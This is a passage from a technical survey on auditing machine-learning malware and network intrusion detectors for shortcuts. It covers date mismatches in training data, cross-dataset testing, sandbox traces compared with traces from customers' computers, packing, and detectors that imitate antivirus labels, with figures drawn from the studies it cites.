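A detector can also score too well because its training data includes apps from after the test period, which lets it learn from malware families that would still be unknown in real use. Training only on apps that predate the test period prevents this, but it doesn't make the benign and malicious apps the same age. Even when the two classes are perfectly matched, future apps can still end up in the training data, as they do in Liu and colleagues' random cross-validation.

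*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) treats these as separate rules and measures the effect of breaking them. It evaluates two detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. MaMaDroid models the order in which functions call each other.

| Design | DREBIN, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenfold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
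| Test malware later than training malware, but benign apps from a different period | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on earlier apps, both classes from the same periods | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Even with the malware in chronological order, using benign apps from another period gave an F1 score 0.19 higher for DREBIN and 0.33 higher for MaMaDroid than the realistic design did. The test apps also differed between designs, so some of the difference could come from apps that were easier to classify.

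Pendlebury and colleagues add that mismatched dates in the training data alone don't inflate the score, because dates don't separate the classes in the test data. The detector may still learn to rely on dates, and it will then score poorly on the matched test data.

### Choosing a date to match

An Android app can have several dates: when the developer built it, when it appeared in a store, when AndroZoo downloaded it, and when somebody first submitted it to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. Chow and colleagues compared these dates for about 430,000 apps published on Google Play from 2021 to 2023. They measured the overlap between the apps published in a given month and those first submitted to VirusTotal that month, where 1 means the two sets are identical. The yearly averages were only 0.13 to 0.23. When they compared publication dates with AndroZoo's download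 dates instead, the averages were 0.24 to 0.76.

The researchers recommend the store's upload date, because they want a dataset that represents what a store contained at a given time. An auditor looking for shortcuts needs to know when the developer wrote and built the app, because function calls and library versions depend on that. If somebody reuploads 2016 malware in 2022, its upload date matches that of a new benign app, but its code is six years older. An attacker can easily change the build date stored in the app, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. After matching on upload date, the auditor should therefore check whether dated functions and permissions are still more common in one class.

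Chow and colleagues applied their recommendations in HYPERCUBE, a dataset of 196,450 apps uploaded to Google Play from 2021 to 2023, with nine benign apps for every malicious one. LAMDA, another recent Android dataset, has more than a million apps spanning 12 years, but it uses AndroZoo's download dates. Chow and colleagues argue that LAMDA does not remove the biases they describe.

The five detectors' average F1 scores over time ranged from 0.27 to 0.46 on data sampled like HYPERCUBE. They ranged from 0.55 to 0.61 on data with the same number of malicious apps but far fewer benign ones, so that malware made up 42% of the data. An auditor who lets the class ratio change during matching could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of a shortcut.

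### Dates in Windows programs

The header of a PE file contains a timestamp that is supposed to record when the program was compiled. *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) compared this timestamp with the date of first submission to VirusTotal for 2.9 million files in EMBER2024. The median gap was 203.5 days for benign files and 3,157 days (more than eight years) for malicious ones.

EMBER2024's training data has about 1.17 million benign files and 1.17 million malicious ones, and VirusTotal first received all of them within the same year. Although the two classes match on submission year, the dates in their file headers differ greatly, so a detector that reads the header timestamp could use it as a shortcut.

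The timestamps are also often wrong. Raff and Kapoor called a timestamp "obviously bad" if it was zero, before 1995, in 2030 or later, more than a day after the file's first submission, or identical in at least 1,000 files. By this rule, 24% of the benign training files and 45% of the malicious ones had bad timestamps, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that the problem is about equally common in both classes. Much of the difference comes from repeated values, which the published rates imply occurred in about 39% of the malicious files and 10% of the benign ones.

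Some attackers falsify the timestamp to hide when they were active or to make a file resemble the files around it. The Lazarus Group, for example, copied timestamps from Windows' calculator and paint programs. But legitimate developers also replace the time with a fixed value so that the same source code always produces an identical file. A strange timestamp is therefore weak evidence of malice on its own, and one shared by many files may identify the tool that built them.

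Header dates can't replace first-submission dates for matching. When Raff and Kapoor sorted the test files by header date, the rank correlation with the true order was only 0.10, where 1 is a perfect match. They also trained models to estimate the first-submission date from the rest of the file. The best model's average error on the main test set was 165 days, or 149 days with the header date as an added input, which is about as good as always guessing the middle of the collection period.

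Researchers without better dates still use header timestamps. *EXE-Bench* (2026) uses them to divide 125,921 Windows programs into periods between 2019 and 2022, because only 33% of the programs were on VirusTotal. The paper calls this choice sound, but if the timestamps are as unreliable as those in EMBER2024, many of the programs are in the wrong period.

### What matching can miss or remove

Matching on several properties quickly uses up the data. If the dataset in the invented example covered three years, the 400 remaining malicious apps would be spread over 72 combinations of store and month, an average of fewer than six apps each. Many combinations would have none. Rare malware families are the most likely to disappear, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling may under-represent them.

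An auditor can match samples only on recorded attributes. For an app from VirusShare, the original store may be unknown, and many apps are in several stores. Even when the store and month are known, benign and malicious apps may differ in language, app type or build tool. A matched dataset can therefore still contain artifacts, including any that the antivirus engines introduced when they labelled it.

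Matching can remove real differences too. If malware in poorly vetted stores is more aggressive, an auditor who keeps only Google Play apps will discard the cases that a behaviour-based detector should find easiest. Differences in age are harder to interpret. Even when Liu and colleagues took both classes from 2018 to 2020, a withdrawn function or permission was among DREBIN's ten most important features for 90% of the malicious apps, compared with 37% of the benign ones. The recorded dates could be wrong, but malware authors may also reuse old code. If they do, matching the classes by the age of their code would remove a difference that exists in real use. Whether a detector should rely on that difference depends on the detector's purpose and on how easily an attacker could update the code.

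## Testing on data collected independently

In a cross-dataset test, the auditor trains the detector on one dataset and scores it on another that different people collected by different means. An artifact of the first collection is unlikely to recur in the second, so the test can expose artifacts that nobody suspected, whereas matching requires a list of suspected attributes. Jacobs and colleagues ran such a test when they tried nPrintML on campus traffic.

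### What the test requires

Both datasets must define their features the same way. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that a flow record depends on the hosts' communication, the network and the configuration of the recording software. If one tool gives durations in seconds and another in milliseconds, a detector will fail for reasons unrelated to attacks. They reduced six public datasets to 12 shared features, converted all durations to seconds, and replaced addresses and ports with broad categories.

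The labels must also mean the same thing in both datasets. If one counts failed attacks as malicious and the other as benign, a detector that classifies them the same way in both will be scored as wrong on one.

No sample should appear in both the training and test datasets, even in a different form. *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Cantone, Marrocco and Bria, 2024) uses four datasets: CIC-IDS-2017, its 2018 successor and a corrected version of each. The corrected versions come from the same recorded packets as the originals. Training a detector on an original and testing it on the corrected version therefore changes the flow-extraction software but not the network or the attacks.

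The auditor should run the test in both directions. Cantone and colleagues cite an experiment in which detectors trained on a version of UNSW-NB15 had an average F1 of 87.9% on BoT-IoT, another intrusion dataset, while detectors trained on BoT-IoT had an F1 of 9.36% on UNSW-NB15. These scores are hard to interpret without the share of attacks in each test set, because a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is that share. It would score 87.9% if 78% of the flows were attacks and 9.36% if 5% were. The auditor should also report recall and the false-positive rate, which don't depend on the share of attacks.

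The auditor can also get a reference score by training the same kind of detector on part of the second dataset and testing it on the rest. If that detector does badly too, the second dataset may simply be harder.

### The "Microsoft or not" detector

The clearest example for Windows malware is *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification* (Raff, Zak and colleagues, 2016). Earlier studies had reported accuracies of 95% or more for detectors that look for short byte sequences, and Raff and colleagues wanted to know what these detectors learn. Each feature records whether a particular six-byte sequence occurs in a file. The researchers started with the 200,000 most common sequences and fitted a linear model with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.

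The researchers assembled two collections of files. One, Group A, followed the usual practice in research. Its training set had 175,875 malicious files from Virus Share, a public archive, and 268,236 benign files from Windows installations. Another 1,195 benign files came from portablefreeware.com and from Cygwin and MinGW, which are collections of programming tools. The benign test files came from Windows 8, which the researchers had kept out of the training set.

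Group B came from an industry partner. It had 200,000 malicious and 200,000 benign training files. These were meant to resemble the programs on ordinary desktop computers, but they excluded Microsoft's own programs. The test files came from a separate batch.

The accuracies below weight both classes equally, so guessing would score 50%. Open Malware, another public archive, contains no benign files, so its row shows recall instead of accuracy.

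| Test files | Trained on Group A | Trained on Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 99.7% | 87.3% |
| Group B | 68.1% | 94.5% |
| Open Malware (recall) | 96.9% | 81.1% |

The detector trained on Group A was almost perfect on a version of Windows it had never processed, but poor on Group B. The same method reached 94.5% on Group B when trained on similar files, so it could classify those files. Group A's training set was also larger, so the amount of training data can't explain the failure. When Raff and colleagues trained on Group B's smaller batch of about 77,000 files, accuracy on Group A's data was still 84.4%.

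The selected features suggest a reason. Under the strongest penalty, the sequences the method chose from Group A included "Mi", "Cor", "orp" and "rpo", pieces of the text "Microsoft Corporation", which appears in most programs that come with Windows. (Windows programs often store text with two bytes per letter, so six bytes hold only three characters.) With an average of only ten sequences, a detector was 91% accurate in cross-validation on Group A. From Group B, the method chose parts of the names of imported functions and of KERNEL32.DLL, a Windows library.

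The false alarms are even better evidence. The detector trained on Group A flagged 39% of the Cygwin and MinGW files and 43% of those from portablefreeware.com. All of these files were in its training set, labeled "benign", so the errors can't be explained by the files being new to it. They made up less than half a percent of the benign training data, so about 500 errors on them added less than 0.2 percentage points to the false-positive rate, and correcting those errors would have improved the fit very little.

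Raff and colleagues conclude that the detector had learned to answer "is it a windows executable?", meaning one that comes with Windows. Its high recall on Open Malware fits this explanation, since those files were all malicious and none came from Microsoft. If its recall was equally high on Group B's malware, its accuracy of 68.1% means it flagged about 61% of Group B's benign files as malicious.

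The comparison between the groups is somewhat uneven because Group B contained no Microsoft programs. The detector trained on Group B therefore had to classify an unfamiliar kind of benign file in Group A, which may account for some of the drop from 94.5% to 87.3%. Its recall of 81.1% on Open Malware also suggests it had partly learned the peculiarities of one company's collection.

In a follow-up, *What Can N-Grams Learn for Malware Detection?*, Zak, Raff and Nicholas trained detectors only on Group B but again tested them on all the collections. They tried sequences of processor instructions, which seem closer to a program's behaviour than fragments of text do. Detectors based on these instructions did poorly on data unlike their training set, so features that seem to capture behaviour need this test as much as any others. Zak and colleagues suspect that earlier detectors succeeded with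 such features because the benign files came from Windows. Researchers were still using Windows system files as their benign sample in 2025.

### Moving to another network

Intrusion detectors often fail on a second dataset even when it resembles the first. Cantone and colleagues ran 1,728 experiments with four types of classifier. The classifiers were nearly perfect when trained and tested on the same dataset, but mostly no better than chance when tested on a different one, apart from a few combinations of attack and dataset. The dataset recorded in 2018 used about 500 machines on Amazon's cloud, compared with 14 machines in the 2017 dataset, but both generated benign traffic by the same method. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that a random forest reached 95.08% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% on TON_IoT, but that its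 accuracy dropped sharply when it was trained on one and tested on the other.

Apruzzese and colleagues advise against moving a whole detector to another network, because networks vary so much. In their experiments, the benign traffic in the training and test sets always comes from the same network, and only the attacks come from elsewhere. This suits an organisation that wants to know whether its detector would catch attacks recorded by others. But the false-positive rate can't change when the benign traffic stays the same, so the test can't show how often a detector would flag benign traffic on a new network. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) therefore distinguishes this design from testing on an entirely new dataset.

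Detectors trained on the botnet dataset CTU-13 had an F1 score of 98.1% on attacks from that dataset and 38.1% on denial-of-service attacks from other datasets. The lower score is expected because CTU-13 contains no denial-of-service attacks.

The high scores in this study are more suspicious. When the researchers trained detectors on one network's benign traffic and other networks' attacks, and tested them on the same mixture, every average F1 was at least 98.6%. When the benign traffic came from UNSW-NB15, the detectors scored 99.9% on botnet attacks from other networks but only 88.6% on those from UNSW-NB15 itself. The attacks from other networks may have been easier to recognise, but the detectors could also have been distinguishing between networks, as the Android detectors did between app stores.

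Apruzzese and colleagues compared feature importances to check whether detectors recognise a botnet by its behaviour. If they do, the same features should matter whichever network supplies the benign traffic. For one botnet, Rbot, the importance of most features differed between the detectors for four networks, and the researchers say they can't rule out an artifact.

### From the sandbox to customers' computers

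Behavioural malware detectors read a trace, which lists what a program does as it runs, such as creating files or starting other programs. Researchers usually record traces in a sandbox, a controlled machine for running suspicious programs, but a detector that protects somebody's computer has to use traces from that computer.

Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, measured how much this matters. They obtained about a million traces that an antivirus company had recorded on customers' Windows computers between January and July 2018, and collected traces from two commercial sandboxes for programs of the same period. They converted all the traces to one format and kept only the types of action that all three sources recorded. The test programs had first appeared after the training programs.

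The table shows how much malware the best of three types of detector found when it flagged 1% of benign programs.

| Training traces | Test traces | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| First sandbox | First sandbox | 93.2% |
| First sandbox | First sandbox, with malware families in the same proportions as on customers' computers | 63.2% |
| First sandbox | Second sandbox | 63.5% |
| First sandbox | Customers' computers | 16.7% |
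| Customers' computers | Customers' computers | 49.5% |

The researchers chose their model settings by the score on customers' computers, so the last two figures are slightly optimistic.

The sandbox explains only part of the 76.5-percentage-point fall in detection between the first row and the fourth. The antivirus company's simpler checks had already dealt with the easy programs, so its behavioural detector received only the difficult ones. The second row reproduces the customers' mix of malware inside the sandbox, and this alone lowers detection by 30 points. In the last row, which is the reference score, even a detector trained on customers' computers finds only about half of the malware there, 33 points more than the sandbox-trained one. That difference may understate how much training in a sandbox reduces detection, because the researchers had only about 500 malicious programs from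 customers' computers for training, and detection was still rising as they added more.

Kaya and colleagues also identified more than 100 of the artifacts. One was SogouExplorer, a Chinese web browser, which appeared in the traces of 9% of the training programs from the first sandbox, all of them malicious. It never appeared in the second sandbox, and on customers' computers it appeared for 0.2% of the programs, none of them malicious. The first sandbox belongs to a Chinese company that had probably installed the browser to make the machine look realistic, and malware that infects other programs then infected it. Infecting other programs is real malicious behaviour, but the name of the infected program depends on what somebody installed. Spotify and Python were artifacts of the same kind in the second sandbox, which belongs to an American company.

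Another artifact comes from malware that stops early when it detects a sandbox. In the first sandbox, very short traces were much more likely to be malicious, and the detector gave them higher scores. On customers' computers, short traces were no more likely to be malicious than others. Inside the sandbox, the detector caught 89.8% of the malware from families that seemed to evade the sandbox and 83.0% of the malware from other families. On customers' computers, it caught 20.4% of the malware from the evasive families and 23.3% from the others, but the evasive group included only 49 programs there, so that small difference could be due to chance.

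These traces are from 2018, and current malware and sandboxes may behave differently.

### Why a lower score is not proof

A second dataset usually differs from the first in several ways, and most of these differences can lower a model's score even when the model has learned no shortcut. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, illustrate how hard it is to separate the causes. They trained four small models on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset from an industrial testbed, and tested them on two others, Gotham 2025 and WUSTL-IIoT-2021. To use the same features across all three datasets, they kept only the protocol, four TCP flags and the ports, and grouped the ports into four broad ranges.

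The F1 score was about 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset. With natural proportions of attacks, it was 0.18 to 0.28 on Gotham and 0.09 to 0.13 on WUSTL. The decision tree's most important feature was the absence of a destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of the attack records in Edge-IIoTset but only 0.42% of those in Gotham and 0.09% of those in WUSTL. Hakim and colleagues argue that reliance on such port categories is enough to explain the failure.

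That explanation doesn't fit the WUSTL results. A detector that has lost its main sign of an attack should miss attacks, yet the tree caught 97.6% of them. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 99% of the benign records, so it labeled almost everything an attack. Differences in the recording software may be the cause. Each record in Edge-IIoTset describes a packet, while each record in WUSTL describes a flow. WUSTL also has no TCP flags, so the researchers filled in zeros. The flags had little influence on the tree in the original data, but a column of constant zeros could still send many records down the wrong branch.

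Base rates complicate the comparison further. The researchers also tested on samples they call balanced, where the tree's F1 on WUSTL was 0.53 instead of 0.13. Its recall and false-positive rate were practically the same in both WUSTL samples, and only the share of attacks differed. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that attacks made up about 37% of the "balanced" sample and 7% of the natural one. A detector that flagged every record would have scored slightly higher than the tree on both samples, with F1 scores of 0.54 and 0.14.

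The "balanced" Gotham sample was only about 10% attacks, almost the same share as in the natural sample. This probably explains why WUSTL looks like the easier network in one evaluation and the harder one in the other, a result that Hakim and colleagues stress.

The study also tested transfer in only one direction, from Edge-IIoTset to Gotham. Adding 14,805 labelled Gotham records to the tree's training data raised its F1 on other Gotham records from 0.17 to 0.64. The 16 features therefore contain useful information about attacks on that network, which the tree could not have learned from Edge-IIoTset alone.

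Rules for choosing and labelling samples can also greatly affect test results. Many malware studies discard files on which antivirus engines disagree. When Kaya and colleagues removed test programs that between one and 19 engines had flagged, detection on customers' computers rose from 49.5% to 66.9% without a change to the detector. A dataset that keeps such files will look harder than one that omits them. Labels can also be wrong. Cantone and colleagues cite error rates of 6.67% for CIC-IDS-2017 and 7.53% for its successor, with more than 75% of the labels wrong for some attacks.

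### Which errors point to a shortcut

The individual errors are more informative than the overall score. If a detector treats Microsoft's name as a sign of a benign file, it is likely to flag harmless programs from other companies and miss malware that contains the name. The auditor can test this by grouping the errors in the second dataset by whether the file contains the name. New malware families would explain missed malware, but not why false alarms are concentrated among files without Microsoft's name.

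Comparing results for the same attack or malware family in both datasets also helps explain a detector's misses. If it catches a port scan in one recording but misses an equivalent scan in another, it didn't miss the second scan because the attack was new. A detector that catches the familiar attacks in both datasets and misses only those absent from its training data was probably trained on too narrow a set.

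Benign samples that look unlike the training data are another clue that a detector may have learned an artifact. Kaya and colleagues used a method that rejects unfamiliar traces, set to reject 10% of the sandbox test traces. It rejected 53% of the malicious traces from customers' computers and 39% of the benign ones. In earlier studies of malware that changes over time, most rejected samples were malicious. When many benign programs look unfamiliar too, the recording environment has probably changed, though this doesn't prove that the detector used an artifact of the old one.

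The auditor can also check whether a group of features raises the score on data from the training source and lowers it on data from other sources. With a more detailed trace format, detectors trained on traces from the first sandbox found up to 97.8% of the malware there and 53.4% in the second sandbox. With the simpler common format, they found 95.0% and 60.7%. The extra detail must have included something useful only in the first sandbox. The flags and window sizes in Atif and Ali's experiment were a more extreme case of this pattern.

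A score far below guessing is even stronger evidence that a detector has learned an artifact, if the metric accounts for the base rate. The Android detectors scored this low when researchers swapped the app stores. Unfamiliar attacks can make a detector no better than guessing, but they rarely make it systematically wrong about both classes. Even with such a low score, the auditor should confirm the suspected artifact by editing it in individual samples.

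### When both datasets share the artifact

A detector that relies on an artifact can still score well on a second dataset if that dataset contains the same artifact. The detector trained on Group A kept its 99.7% accuracy on Windows 8 because those files also came from Microsoft. Its 96.9% recall on Open Malware would also have looked like independent confirmation, but Open Malware collects malware in much the same way as Virus Share.

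Testing on a second sandbox can leave an artifact partly hidden. A researcher who trained on one sandbox and tested only on the other would have measured a drop from 93.2% to 63.5% and missed the much larger drop on customers' computers. Traces of the WannaCry ransomware from the two sandboxes had an average distance of 0.28, on a scale where similar traces are near 0, compared with 0.67 between the first sandbox and customers' computers. Testing on the second sandbox would reveal the SogouExplorer artifact, because the program isn't installed there, but may not reveal the short-trace artifact, since malware that avoids one sandbox may well avoid the other.

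Testing in a second sandbox is still better than testing only in the first. For one type of detector trained in the first sandbox, ranking versions by their score there barely predicted their ranking on customers' computers (a correlation of 0.03). Ranking them by their score in the second sandbox predicted it better (a correlation of 0.45).

Before choosing a second dataset, the auditor should compare how the makers of both datasets carried out each step that might have left an artifact in the first. A different name or year does not make a dataset independent. For example, a shortcut based on how benign traffic was generated could work on both CIC-IDS-2017 and its successor. Malware collections from unrelated organisations can also share a source of artifacts, because researchers usually label them with the same antivirus engines.

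## Checking whether the detector imitates antivirus labels

Researchers usually get antivirus labels for a malware dataset by submitting each file to VirusTotal. VirusTotal looks for an earlier report on the file and, if there is none, forwards the file to 71 security companies, each of which returns a verdict (*Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques*, 2025). The researchers then choose a label threshold and label the file malicious if at least that many companies flag it.

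Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained their labelling, 82 used a threshold, and 50 called a file malicious if at least one engine flagged it.

Recent datasets have stricter labeling rules. For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues labeled a file benign only if no engine flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after its first submission. They labeled it malicious if at least five engines with no known business ties to each other flagged it, and discarded the rest. *LAMDA* (2025) introduces an Android dataset that labels apps with no detections as benign and apps with four or more as malicious.

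### Why copying the engines raises the score

Suppose a test set has 1,000 files labelled malicious, but 100 of them are harmless programs that the antivirus engines flagged only because they were packed. A detector that is right about every file flags the other 900, so its measured recall is 90%. A detector that also flags the 100 harmless programs because they are packed scores 100%. Training also favours the second detector, because the training labels contain the same mistake.

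Any check that compares the detector's output with antivirus labels will miss errors the detector learned from those labels. If an auditor removes the features that reveal packing, the score falls, so those features appear to be good evidence of malware. Matching the malicious and harmless programs by source and date doesn't correct the wrong labels. Counterfactual edits avoid this problem because an auditor who packs a harmless program knows the result is harmless without consulting an antivirus engine.

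### Packing as a shortcut

A packed (compressed or encrypted) program restores its original code in memory when it runs. Packers hide malware's code, but legitimate companies also use them to prevent copying and protect trade secrets. *Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* (2021) notes that it is impractical for most antivirus engines to run every program they scan. They have to judge a packed program largely by the features visible without running it.

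Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020), in *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, measured how packing affects a detector. They collected 50,724 Windows programs: 4,396 unpacked benign ones, 12,647 packed benign ones and 33,681 packed malicious ones. They first trained a random forest on equal numbers of unpacked benign and packed malicious programs. On new programs of the same two kinds, it falsely flagged 2.6% of the benign ones and missed 3.8% of the malware. It falsely flagged 23.4% of packed benign programs.

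That figure may be too low. The researchers kept a program only if a majority of seven well-known engines, a security company's sandbox and, if available, a second source all agreed on its label. The packed benign programs that engines most often mislabel were therefore the most likely to be missing.

The researchers then replaced unpacked benign training programs with packed ones in steps, keeping the size of the training set fixed. The detector's false-positive rate fell on packed programs but rose from 3.2% to 16.2% on unpacked ones, because it had fewer benign unpacked examples to train on. It also missed slightly more malware.

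They repeated the experiment with programs they had packed themselves, using the same nine packers for both classes. With no packed benign programs in training, the forest flagged 99.8% of the packed benign test programs. When all the benign training programs were packed, it flagged 16.0%. The 99.8% rate is far higher than the earlier 23.4%, probably because every malicious training file now carried traces of one of only nine packers.

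Even when both classes contain packed examples, a detector can learn a shortcut if the classes use different packers. In another experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues used four packers for the benign training programs and the other five for the malicious ones, then swapped the two groups of packers in the test set. The detector had learned to recognise the packers, so its accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.6%, depending on how they were divided.

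For detectors trained on all the packers but one, the false-positive rate on programs packed with the omitted packer also varied, from 5% to 83%.

Finally, the researchers wrote their own packer, which encrypts the whole program and hides everything about it except its size and a measure of randomness that varies with size. A detector trained on these files still reached 72.7% accuracy, because the benign programs in the collection tended to be larger. When the researchers removed those two features and chose the remaining ones using balanced data, accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

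### Commercial engines and packed programs

In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted packed programs to VirusTotal, 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious for each packer. They examined six engines that, according to their makers, used machine learning to classify files without running them. These engines flagged 67% to 92% of the benign programs, depending on the engine and the packer.

The published error rates also imply that, for every packer, each engine flagged malicious and benign programs at rates within two percentage points of each other. The verdicts on these files therefore carried almost no information about whether a program was malicious.

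Other engines also flag harmless programs when they are packed. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs from a fresh Windows 10 installation with Themida, a commercial packer, and more than ten engines flagged 564 of them. Those 564 would count as malware even under the ten-engine threshold in the experiment with Chinese and Google Play malware described earlier. In a similar experiment in 2013, researchers packed almost 8,000 Windows system files that no engine had flagged beforehand, according to Dark Reading's *Unpacking Packed Malware*. Aghakhani and colleagues report that in that experiment, at least ten engines flagged 96.7% of the files packed with three of the four packing tools used.

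These tests probably overstate the problem for ordinary commercial software. Companies don't normally ship packed copies of Windows system files, so flagging one is somewhat reasonable. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by obfuscating two harmless programs, a text editor and a sorting program of their own, to produce 80 new files. They also made 120 new malicious files from four known ransomware programs. About three quarters of the engines flagged at least one of the harmless files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. Some reputable engines, including Microsoft's and Symantec's, seemed to rely heavily on obfuscation as a sign of malware. Kaspersky's caught most of the malware with relatively few false alarms.

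No threshold worked well on these files. Zhu and colleagues had to set the threshold between 45 and 55 detections to reach 95% precision, and doing so missed about half the malware. Any threshold from 2 to 15 worked well when the benign class was 156 ordinary, unobfuscated programs. Both tests are small, and the obfuscated one covers only six original programs.

Aghakhani and colleagues warn of an "endless loop" in which antivirus engines flag packed benign programs, researchers use the verdicts as labels, and detectors trained on those labels help to label the next dataset.

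### Unwanted programs and engines that agree too easily

Engines also differ in how they label adware, which shows intrusive advertisements, and programs that change browser settings or arrive bundled with other software. Whether these count as malicious depends partly on each company's policy. A threshold of five engines turns those policies into a yes-or-no label, and a detector can learn the resulting arbitrary boundary. It may then correctly identify what a program does but make a different decision about blocking it than a customer would.

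A threshold counts each verdict as separate evidence. Suppose five antivirus products each wrongly flag 5% of harmless packed programs. All five will flag about one such program in 3.2 million if their mistakes are independent, but one in 20 if they all use the same underlying engine.

Zhu and colleagues compared the verdicts of 65 engines over about a year and found groups that behaved much more like the second case. In one group of six, which included BitDefender and ESET-NOD32, a typical pair gave nearly identical verdicts over time on 98% of the files. One mistake shared by that group could push a file over a threshold of five.

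Joyce and colleagues' rule about business ties reduces this risk but may not remove it. Another group in Zhu and colleagues' data contained Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee engines, although three separate companies ran them. Some engines, including AegisLab and F-Secure, tended to change a verdict within a week of others making the same change, which Zhu and colleagues describe as influence. This pattern makes the verdicts weaker as independent votes, though it doesn't prove copying, since several companies could have reacted to the same news.

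### How often the labels change

Zhu and colleagues submitted 14,423 Windows files that were new to VirusTotal and requested a fresh scan every day for 13 months. The engines changed their verdicts 2.6 million times. More than half of these changes were brief reversals, in which an engine switched its verdict and typically switched back the next day. About two thirds of all changes coincided with an engine update.

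With a threshold of one, the most popular choice in the surveyed papers, 41.6% of the files had a label that changed at least once during the study, compared with 3.1% with a threshold of two. A stable label can still be wrong, since twenty engines may flag the same harmless packed text editor every day.

Some researchers wait before they trust a label. *SEED* (2026), a method for updating malware detectors over time, tests delays of one, three and 11 months before adding new files to the examples it keeps for retraining. Waiting helps when antivirus engines later revise a file's label, but it can't correct errors that remain in the engines' results.

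Labels rarely seem to change from malware to benign when several engines have flagged the file. In LAMDA, 2,985 of the 369,906 apps in the malware class (0.8%) count as benign on newer reports. The share was 5.2% for apps from 2017.

### What happens to the uncertain middle

Discarding files on which engines disagree can raise a detector's score, as it did for Kaya and colleagues. The measured accuracy then applies only to the files that were easiest for the engines to classify. In the invented example below, experts have correctly determined whether each of 10,000 files is malicious.

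| Engines that flag the file | Benign files | Malicious files | False alarms by the detector | Malware missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 98.0% |
| 1 to 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 400 | 65.0% |
| 5 or more | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 100 | 95.0% |
| All except the middle | 6,000 | 2,000 | 120 | 100 | 97.3% |
| All files | 7,000 | 3,000 | 420 | 500 | 90.8% |

A researcher who drops the middle group reports an accuracy of 97.3%, a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%. On all the files, the same detector has a recall of 83% and a false-positive rate of 6%. Every label in the smaller test is correct.

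*Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) finds the same pattern in real data. Detectors caught a larger share of the malware when the labels required more engines to flag an app. The study also tested detectors on "greyware", apps with too few detections for a clear label. On average, the detectors classified 35% of these apps as benign. When the researchers had the apps scanned again, 27.2% were now labeled benign and 28.1% malware, so dropping greyware removes many apps that later get a clear label.

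Raising the threshold from four engines to ten removes 58% of the malicious apps in LAMDA. To test whether doubtful labels hurt detectors, the LAMDA researchers kept all the benign apps and only the malware that exactly four engines had flagged, then exactly five, and so on up to 13. For one tree-based detector, F1 on apps from the training period was 0.85 at four detections and 0.86 at ten. The researchers conclude that label noise is probably not the main reason detectors fail on later apps.

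This is reasonable evidence about failures over time, but it is weak evidence about imitation because the test labels come from the same engines as the training labels. The class ratio also changes. Subtracting the published totals gives about 45,000 malicious apps with exactly four detections and 17,000 with exactly ten, while the number of benign apps stays at 638,475. F1 usually falls when malware becomes rarer, so a steady F1 could mean that the malware with ten detections was easier to recognise.

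*MH-1M* (2025), which presents another large Android dataset, recommends a threshold of four based on an earlier experiment. The researchers had labelled their apps with each threshold from one to eight, trained a detector on each version and compared the scores. This reasoning is circular because the best-scoring threshold is the one whose labels are easiest for a detector to reproduce, and those labels could be easy to reproduce because they follow a crude rule.

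### Testing for imitation

An auditor should first check that the engines' verdicts are not among the detector's inputs. EMBER2024 stores the share of engines that flagged each file alongside its features. *Beyond the Wrapper* reused Aghakhani and colleagues' data and had to remove columns called "malicious_vt" and "benign_vt" before training.

The most direct test is to have experts relabel a sample without seeing the antivirus verdicts. The sample should include a larger share of packed files and files that few engines detect, since the engines' labels are most likely to be wrong there. The auditor then counts how often the detector matches the engines on files where the experts overrule them. If it matches on 34 of 40 such files, it shares most of the engines' mistakes.

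Those 34 files might be hard to classify. To check, the auditor can train a second detector of the same kind on labels from another source, such as sandbox behaviour that analysts have confirmed. If the second detector matches the engines' labels on only 12 of the 40 files, the training labels probably caused much of the difference between the two detectors.

Small samples can't show that labels are nearly perfect. Aghakhani and colleagues inspected 100 benign programs that their tools had labeled unpacked and found no packed ones, which shows with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 3%. They also inspected 20 malicious programs with the same label, and 18 were packed.

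Some datasets take their labels from evidence other than antivirus results. *AndroTruth* (2025) takes its Android malware from experts' technical reports. It includes samples of the Gigabud family that no engine flagged, which the usual rule would label benign. *MASCOT* (2025) starts from malware source code. Its researchers compiled the programs and submitted 1,161 of them to VirusTotal, where 9.9% went undetected although their documentation described them as malicious. Some of these programs may not work as described, so their labels need checking too.

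Next, the auditor varies the threshold and retrains the detector each time. The auditor should test every version on the same expert-labelled files, so that only the training data changes. Reporting recall separately for each number of antivirus detections also shows whether a good average depends on malware that nearly every engine recognises.

The "challenge" set in EMBER2024 provides another test. It contains 6,315 malicious files that no engine flagged at first but at least five unrelated engines flagged later. Joyce and colleagues tested a tree-based detector on these files together with the ordinary benign test files. Its AUROC was 0.997 on the main test set but 0.954 here, which means it ranked a random malicious file below a random benign one about 15 times as often with the challenge files.

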